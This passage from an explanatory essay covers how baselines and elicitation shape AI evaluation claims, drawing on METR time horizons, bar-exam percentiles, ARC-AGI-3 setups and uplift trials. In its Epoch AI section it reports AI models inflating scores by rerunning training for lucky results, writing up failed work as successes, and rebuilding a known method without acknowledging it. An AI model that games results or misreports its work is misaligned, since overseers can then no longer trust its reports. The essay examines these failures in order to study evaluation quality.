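As with kernel B, the kernels with the higher score are further from the hardware limit.

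Another system, *ForgeKernel* (2026), ranked first on the fourth board on October 30 with a score of 0.815. It matched or beat expert implementations in 18 of 22 comparisons and came within 1% of them in three more.

Whether AI-written code beats expert code depends on which expert code it is compared with, as *KernelShift* (2026) shows with kernels for CPUs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that was 2.57 times as fast as expert code from ncnn, an open-source library for neural networks, but the ncnn code reached only 7% to 8% of the hardware limit. Code from another expert-written library, KleidiAI, reached 43%, and Claude's code was only 0.70 times as fast.

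## Comparing AI with people and with earlier systems

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the AI system. It can be weak for reasons that don't apply to software. People may lack background knowledge, run out of time, or earn more by giving up. The same AI score can therefore be far above one group's score and below another's.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulation of the bar exam that most American lawyers have to pass. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, compared the reported score of 298 with the scores of several groups of test takers.

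| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile | On the essays alone |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test takers (estimate) | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed (estimate) | 45th to 48th | 15th |

The top-10% claim appears to rest on the February figures. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-timers. The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so Martínez estimated the last two rows from average scores and pass rates, assuming scores follow a bell curve. On that assumption, about 30% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, so among the 70% who passed, it beat (62 − 30)/70, or about 46%.

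Which row of the table to use depends on the claim. GPT-4 scored well above the usual pass mark, which can be shown without a percentile. The claim that it matched qualified lawyers should be judged by the last row, where it was about average overall and weak on essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion.

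### Who sets the time for a task

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with one and 305 without. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines and concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. Readers often can't tell who took part or under what conditions, so the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks for those details.

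The research group METR documents its human baselines unusually well, so their weaknesses are visible. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. They measure a task's length by how long it takes people, then fit a curve to the system's successes and failures:

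p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so p is 50% when t equals h. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons for an 80% chance of success were four to six times shorter.

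Every time horizon h therefore depends on the people whose attempts set the task length t. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts from professionals with about five years of experience on average. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times and ignores failed attempts. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8. The recorded length is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours, although a typical person might need much longer. Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, so it understates what AI can do.

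METR had a reason to drop the contractors' failures, since its payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early to move on to a task where they expected to earn more. When Kwa and colleagues applied the AI formula to the contractors and counted their failures, the human time horizon came out at about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, this would mean that o3 had already overtaken the professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because many failures came from the incentives and not from the difficulty of the work.

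Long tasks have the weakest baselines because few people finish them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's newer set has 228 tasks, including 31 estimated to take eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 estimates come from timing people, and the rest are forecasts by someone familiar with the task. As AI systems improve, their time horizons move into this range, so comparisons with people depend more on these forecasts.

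### Maintainers and contractors

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much familiarity with a project affects how fast a person works. They used five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed the maintainers, who knew the code, and outside contractors, who did not. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both solutions were good enough to use. On a harder issue, the maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 minutes and produced a solution that still needed changes.

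GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried the same issues. Their success rates were lower than the maintainers' times would predict but were consistent with the contractors' times. All three scored zero on every attempt at the 20-minute issue. A two-hour time horizon is therefore best read as two hours of work by a skilled newcomer.

If the same ratio applied to every task, o3's 110-minute horizon would be only 6 to 22 minutes when measured by maintainers' time. The true correction is probably smaller, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge. The ratio is also imprecise because it comes from only five issues. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a 5- to 18-fold correction for using maintainers instead of contractors would delay the date when AI reaches a given horizon by 16 to 29 months, but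 it would not change the doubling time as long as the ratio stayed constant.

Experienced employees are still a hard baseline for AI to match. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

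### AI agents against 28 safety researchers

Two studies from 2026 compared AI with human researchers, and their results seem to conflict. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents beat experienced researchers at reducing faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The agents and the researchers worked under very different conditions.

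| | AI agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five agents per fault, all running Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 people with 2.5 years in AI safety on average |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours each |
| Feedback | A score after every method | None |
| Methods tried | About 150 per fault | 30 in total, on seven of the ten faults |
| Computing | About 30 minutes of training on one GPU per method | No experiments of their own; the study's team trained each idea with three random seeds |
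| Cost of labor | About $4 an hour per agent | $150 an hour |

Chen and colleagues scored each method on several benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model tells the truth in 40% of test cases and training raises this to 70%, training has closed 30 of the 60 percentage points between the model and a perfect result, or 50% of the gap. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities scored zero. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers worked on, and took an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

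The agents beat the researchers at a lower labor cost. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per fault, which would cost around $5,000 at eight hours per idea. The agents' big advantage was feedback. They could see which methods worked, read one another's results and build on the best code. The researchers had to submit each idea without ever seeing it run, although people doing research can normally test their ideas.

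If the agents worked at a steady pace for the full 48 hours, they would have tried about 20 methods by the time they passed the best human idea. The result would then compare the best of about 20 scored attempts with the best of four unscored ones. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favors the agents, just as it favored lucky designs in the searches for AI agent programs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

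Their other test of human ideas was fairer. They ran the agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of runs did about equally well, which is decent evidence that the agents didn't need a person to choose their initial direction, at least when a benchmark can score the results within an hour or so.

The study also includes a much stronger human baseline. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and compared the result with the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5's version scored 65% on a behavioral audit, and the released version scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but it optimized for the ten faults the audit measured, whereas a company's training has to cover far more.

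### Epoch AI's comparison with a published method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder comparison, in which Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a way to improve language models after pretraining. The models started from a strong existing method. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and could run experiments and revise its ideas, but had no internet access.

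On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of its improvement came from rerunning nearly identical training until chance produced a better score. Comparing scores at similar running times and excluding the reruns cut the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models wrote up their work as if they had succeeded.

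The choice of baseline changes how impressive this result sounds. In a hypothetical example, the existing method scores 40, the human invention 60 and the AI's method 43. The AI has beaten a strong existing method by 3 points, but it has achieved only 15% of the improvement that people made. Only the second comparison addresses Epoch's question, which was whether AI can match human inventors.

SDPO may be too strong a baseline for some claims. Epoch picked it after it had been published as a success, whereas most research ideas fail. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. Epoch's result shows that these models could not reproduce one good piece of human research, but it doesn't show that they are worse than an average researcher with the same budget. To test that, Epoch would have to give human teams the same starting point and count their failures too.

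The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of recalling it, so the test measures how well they carry out a known idea, not whether they can invent one. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, but still did worse than the original.

The two studies are compatible. Chen's agents had quick, reliable scores and were compared with people who had no feedback. Epoch's models worked on a more open-ended problem and were compared with a human result that had already succeeded. Together, the studies suggest that in 2026 AI was good at searching for improvements when a benchmark could score each attempt quickly, but much weaker at inventing a significant new training method. Neither study compared people and AI given the same time, computing and feedback.

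### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

Comparisons between AI models also depend on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and settings used to bring out a trained model's best performance. Changing these can affect a score more than switching to a new model does. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3% with another.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, explains its two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long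 conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The analysis gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard run cost more than the adapted run at every effort level, so a bigger budget does not explain the gap. At maximum effort, the standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapted run $17,000. In the standard setup, the model has to keep working out things that the adapted setup lets it remember.

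The standard score compares models from different companies on the same simple interface. The adapted score measures how well one model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the adapted score of 99.9%, which fairly represents what the product can do. Comparing an adapted score with a rival's standard one would be misleading. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score of 70.3% but far below its adapted score of 100%, so mixing the setups reverses the ranking.

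The adapted setup is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Leaving out the people who failed makes the baseline stronger than the typical member of the public, but a group of expert players would probably set a stronger one.

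In a third setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. The model built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### What the control group can use

An AI system can also help a person with a task without doing all of it. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to use the system or to join a control group, which is the baseline. The result depends heavily on what the control group can use.

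In an invented example, 2% of people complete a task with no help, 10% with a search engine, 15% with last year's AI model and 18% with the newest one. The newest model's uplift is then a factor of 9, 1.8 or 1.2, depending on the control group. The factor of 9 includes the benefit people could already get from a search engine. Comparing the newest model only with last year's excludes the benefit the older model already provided, so a series of small gains between models could hide a large total effect.

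One of the largest uplift trials tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet, including search engines and YouTube, but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked without an instructor for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus.

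| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI did not improve the main outcome. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded, and it includes the possibility that AI more than doubled the success rate. Even ten successes with AI and five without would not have been statistically significant.

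The other results suggest a modest benefit. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

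The internet was a strong baseline. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Comparing the AI group with people who had only printed manuals might have shown a much larger uplift, but it would have been little help in estimating what AI adds for someone who already has a phone. The models tested are more than a year old, so the trial does not show how much current ones would help.

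METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, used an older model as the baseline. Participants had eight hours to reduce the running time of a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 had after eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

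METR's pilot measured the gain from switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 on a single task. It couldn't measure the gain from using AI at all, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times faster than working alone, and the two gains multiply, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times faster than working alone (1.5 × 1.8).

Control groups without AI are becoming harder to run. In late 2025 METR repeated an earlier trial in which software developers submitted real tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The new trial had 57 developers, but METR warned that they had submitted tasks selectively and that the reported times were unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the results for that reason. If developers hold back the tasks on which they would most miss AI, the measured uplift will be too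 low.

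## How capability evaluations can guard against inflated gaps

A weak baseline makes a new system's lead look too large, and poor elicitation of the new system makes it look too small.

In a hypothetical example, with good prompts, a new model solves 70% of a set of tasks and an older model, the baseline, solves 55%. Bad prompts lower either model's score by 10 points.

| Who gets good prompts | New model | Baseline | Measured gap |
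|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Only the new model | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Only the baseline | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Neither | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

When neither model gets good prompts, the gap between their scores is right but both scores are too low. If a company requires extra safeguards at a score of 65%, the new model would go without them.

Developers rely on such comparisons when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety tests help determine whether a model is ready and which safeguards it needs, and that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests someone built. If the tests overstate how much danger a model adds, the developer may hold back a useful product or add filters that block nurses and security researchers along with criminals. If they understate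 it, the developer releases the model with safeguards too weak for what determined users will get it to do.

Forecasters can make the same two errors. They will expect milestones too early if they take an inflated gap as a sign of progress, and too late if they rely on poorly elicited scores. In the second case, they may also mistake a later improvement in prompting for a leap in the models themselves.

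A company gains from a weak baseline when it advertises a model, but from a strong baseline and half-hearted elicitation when it argues that the model is safe to release. Evaluators running a safety test therefore have to put real effort into eliciting the tested model's capabilities, as well as demanding a strong baseline.

### How unequal tuning separates identical methods

Tuning alone can create a gap, and Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for how much. Researchers run N trials of a method with randomly chosen settings and sort the scores from the lowest, v_1, to the highest, v_N. The expected best score of n trials is then

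E(n) = Σ v_i × [(i/N)^n − ((i−1)/N)^n]

The term (i/N)^n is the chance that all n trials land among the lowest i scores. Subtracting ((i−1)/N)^n leaves the chance that the best trial scores exactly v_i.

If four trials scored 60, 62, 66 and 70, the expected score of a single trial is their average, 64.5. The expected best score of four trials weights those scores by 1/256, 15/256, 65/256 and 175/256, which gives about 68.5. If two teams used the same method, but one ran a single trial and the other reported the best of four, their results would differ by about 4 points on average.

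Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low, because it lets the same trial count more than once. Averaging the best score over every possible set of n different trials removes the bias.

| Trials | Original formula | Sets of different trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
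| 3 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| 4 | 68.5 | 70.0 |

The corrected gap between the identical methods is 5.5 points. Four trials are too few to estimate either number well, but the direction of the error is clear.

Unequal tuning can also change which method wins. Dodge's group compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a small neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 tuning trials, and the network did better with more. Comparisons that gave each method five trials or fifty would therefore have different winners, and both results would be correct for their budgets.

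The group also used the formula to estimate how much tuning went into published scores. One paper had introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another and reported that it beat three baselines. The new model needed about 20 trials to match its published score, while the simplest baseline needed only 2. With many trials, every model did substantially better than its published score. These estimates depend on the range of settings that Dodge's group searched, because the original paper did not report its own.

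Researchers can use the formula to correct an uneven comparison after the experiments are finished. If a new method had 50 trials and its baseline had 10, they can report the new method's expected best of 10 without any more training. The formula can't estimate results for more trials than researchers have run. It also assumes that the settings were chosen at random, so it doesn't apply when a researcher adjusts them by hand after each result.

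### Eliciting the tested model

For a finished language model, elicitation takes the place of tuning. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on elicitation called *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* treats elicitation as an experiment in which evaluators change prompts and settings, record the effect of each change and keep a list of what they discarded.

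The main danger in this process is that evaluators choose the prompt that happens to suit the test questions. The network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- Two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- 70% to 80% for trying out prompts and settings
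- 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators do not look at until they have finished tuning

Splitting a benchmark makes the final score less precise. On 100 questions, the score of a model that solves half of all such problems has a standard error of 5 points. If only 20 of the questions count toward the final score, the standard error is about 11 points, which could hide most of the gaps in this field. The network adds that the split percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. With a small benchmark, evaluators may do better to tune on questions from another source and keep the whole benchmark for the final score.

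A comparison can be fair even if each model gets a different prompt. According to the network, evaluators should always score the answers by the same criteria, but they can learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that works badly on it. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do should use the best prompt they can find for it, while those who want to predict how it will perform in a particular product should copy the conditions in that product. The two ARC-AGI-3 setups likewise serve different purposes, so both scores are worth reporting.

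A comparison of peak performance requires equal effort on each model. If evaluators spend two weeks on prompts for the new model but run the old one with last year's prompt, the baseline is weak, even if that prompt was the best available when they wrote it.

### Safeguards and how they fail

**Equal tuning budgets** remove the advantage that the formula measures. They require extra computing, and equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal effort, as with AdamW and Muon. In Dodge's sentiment experiment, one trial took an average of 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics processor and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so equal time would give logistic regression 25 times as many trials. Neither budget accounts for the years in which other researchers learned which settings work well for a popular method, and Dodge's group doubts that any simple rule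 can make such comparisons fair. Reporting results for both equal trials and equal time at least shows whether the winner depends on the choice of budget.

**Asking a rival method's advocates to run the baseline** helps when the claimant lacks the expertise to run it well. The claimant fixes the task, the budget and a hidden set of test questions, then asks the advocates for the best result they can get. ECMWF's role in the weather comparisons comes close to this arrangement. The main drawback is delay, and the claimant also has to reveal an unpublished result to competitors. Advocates may refuse, or may know only their own tool. Q-CTRL consulted ITensor's developers, for example, but TeNPy turned out to be much faster. Asking the advocates of several rival methods reduces the risk of missing a better tool.

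**Registering the comparison in advance** means publishing a dated plan that names the baselines, budgets, measure of success and stopping rule before anyone sees the results. The claimant then can't drop a baseline that did too well or switch to a more flattering measure. The plan takes little time to write, but a claimant can still register a weak baseline, so outsiders need a chance to object before the experiment starts.

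Registration seems to be rare in AI evaluation. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Its field for a link to a registered plan is empty for every benchmark, though that may only be because none of its source databases collects such links.

**Rewards for closing the gap** give outsiders a reason to look for a better baseline. The Quantum Advantage Tracker invites such challenges but leaves challengers to find their own motivation. A claimant could instead pay, say, $10,000 for each halving of the claimed speedup. Cutting a speedup from 100 to 1.2 takes about 6.4 halvings and would earn about $64,000. The total would be the same whether one team did it in a single step or several did it in stages, so nobody would gain by holding back part of an improvement to claim later.

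The claimant must also pay for checking the entries and must publish the task in enough detail for others to attempt it. The need to publish rules out many tests of dangerous abilities, unless vetted teams can work on them in private. An unclaimed reward may mean that the problem is hard or only that nobody tried, and small payments for documented failed attempts would help to show which.

Outside checks of AI scores are scarce. In Reuel's collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Several organizations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of those. Some of these differences may come from random variation, which the 5% threshold does not account for.

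Evaluators can **date their claims and name every rival they tried**. This takes almost no extra work, though it weakens the headline. It doesn't improve the baseline, but it helps readers judge how strong a claim the baseline can support. A claimant can still pad the list with poor rivals, and news reports tend to drop the qualifications. Even so, specialists can see which rivals are missing and test them.

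### A sentence for reporting a gap

A claimant could fit most of this information into one sentence. For an invented comparison of AI models, it might read:

> As of December 1, 2026, model A solved 62% of 1,000 test tasks. Model B, the best of the four rivals we tried (B, C, D and E), solved 55%. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 11 for similar tasks. Each model got 20 tuning trials on separate tasks and $1 per test task. B's own developers supplied its settings.

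In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Claims about what a model can do usually concern the wider range, where the uncertainty is larger because it includes the error from the choice of questions. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider range.

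Google could have followed the same pattern in its 2019 claim by naming the Schrödinger-Feynman program as the best method it had considered and saying that the 10,000-year estimate applied only to that program.

Few published results come with this much detail. Reuel and colleagues checked whether results included a few settings needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the results. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator had scored a model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators reported an average of 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none.

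The cost of running the models is just as hard to find. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older kinds of benchmark. None of the eight reported the cost, so readers could not check whether the agents had equal budgets. The sample is small and only one person did the scoring, but it takes little judgment to tell whether a paper reports a cost.

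### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark tests of language models. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments by March 31. There appears to be no final version yet, and the international network still cited the draft in July.

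The draft covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. The network took three of its design principles from the draft: comparisons should be meaningful, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft also asks evaluators to state their uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also covers elicitation, which it calls "performance optimization".

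The network's guidance is much more specific about elicitation than about baselines. It says evaluators "should consider using human or AI baselines", depending on the purpose of the test, and that a baseline should be statistically robust. It does not explain how to find the strongest baseline, how much effort to spend on it or who should run it. An evaluator could follow all the advice on prompting a new model, compare the result with an old model's published score, and still report an inflated gap.

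The document's scope explains some of this. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents and trials of human uplift, where the choice of baseline matters most, and refers readers elsewhere for the last two.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets broader requirements. As the network summarizes them, evaluations must have internal validity (the result comes from the thing being tested and not from a flaw in the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (it holds up when someone repeats the work). The code also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that keeps the risk of underestimating a model low. A badly tuned baseline arguably violates internal validity, because the poor tuning causes part of the gap. But the requirement is general, so developers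 are left to decide how strong a comparison has to be.

Guidance on uplift is at an earlier stage. On November 24, 2026, NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for super intelligence). NIST is taking comments until February 22, so any final rules on what a control group may use will come after that.

### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

In their safety frameworks, some developers consider a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools, including rival models. They reason that withholding a model protects nobody if the same help is freely available elsewhere. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce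 the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, which rises with every new model if it includes the models already released. Suppose 4% of beginners can complete a dangerous task with a search engine. Five companies release models in turn, and each model makes success 1.2 times as likely as the best one before it. After the fifth release, 10% of beginners succeed, about 2.5 times the original share, yet each company can truthfully report a factor of only 1.2. If every company used the latest rival as its baseline, a rule that requires stronger safeguards at a factor of 1.5 would never apply. With the search engine as the baseline, the rule would apply from the third model, which has a factor of 1.73.

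The comparison is also misleading if the baseline is not available to the people who might cause harm. A rival model may be just as capable but refuse dangerous requests. Its capability with the refusals removed is the wrong baseline, unless people can easily get around them. That baseline is suitable for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it.

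Reporting two gaps would solve most of this problem. The gap between a new model and the best tool now available shows what one release changes, which a developer needs to know to decide whether holding the model back would help. The gap between the model and a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI models, shows how much the total risk has grown, which governments need to know to decide whether the industry as a whole has added too much risk.

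When a control group without AI is no longer practical, evaluators could instead multiply the gains from one model to the next, but the errors accumulate. If each of five gains has an independent error of about 20%, their product has an error of about 45%. Keeping the tasks and results from an early control group would help, as long as later participants are similar enough to compare with that group.

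### Objections to demanding strong baselines

Researchers usually can't know the best possible baseline, though GPU code is a rare case where they can use hardware limits to calculate how much room for improvement is left. They can still make a precise claim if they honestly report the best baseline they found and how much effort they put into finding it.

Tuning the baseline more than the new system can make a claimed improvement much harder to criticize. Dodge's group gives the example of an older type of language model that other researchers had tuned for 1,500 rounds. If a new model beats it after fewer rounds, tuning the new model further can only widen the gap. If the new model loses, either the model itself or its smaller tuning budget could be responsible.

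A flat tuning curve is weaker evidence than it looks that a method is close to its limit. In the example with four trials, the expected best score rises by 2.1, then 1.2, then 0.7 points. The curve would level off even if a better setting lay just outside the range of the search, because the formula can never exceed the highest score already seen.

The compute needed to tune a baseline varies widely. All 50 trials of logistic regression in Dodge's experiment took about 78 seconds of training. Another model in the study needed about 55 trials and 18 days on a GPU to match its published score, and tuning a large language model from scratch can take far more compute. When equal tuning is impractical, the claimant can use the formula to report the new method's score at the baseline's smaller tuning budget, which requires only the scores from trials the claimant has already run.

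Many papers in this field have left out basic details of their tuning. Dodge's group examined 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language technology. Only 10% gave the number of tuning trials, and 8% gave the range of settings searched. Anyone who has done the tuning can report both without running more experiments. Researchers who lack the resources for a strong baseline can still say so and make a smaller claim.

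The effort put into finding a strong baseline should also match the stakes. A modest search is reasonable for a small study of a new training method. A company that cites a gap as a reason to release a model to millions of people, or to remove a safeguard, can afford to pay rival experts for a few weeks.

Critics have the benefit of hindsight. They know which score they have to beat, can choose the claims that look weakest, and may use methods or chips that did not exist when the claim was made. A critic who tries 100 baselines and reports only the winner makes the same mistake as a researcher who gives 100 trials to the new method alone. Critics should report their own searches by the same rules as the researchers they criticize.

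When judging the people who made a claim, it is fair to compare their result only with baselines available at the time. Yang and Wang followed this rule, and under it nobody can fault Google's team for not using the tensor-network algorithm of 2021. But for someone deciding today whether to buy a machine or release a model, the relevant baseline is the best one available now, even if that comparison is unfair to the people who made the original claim.
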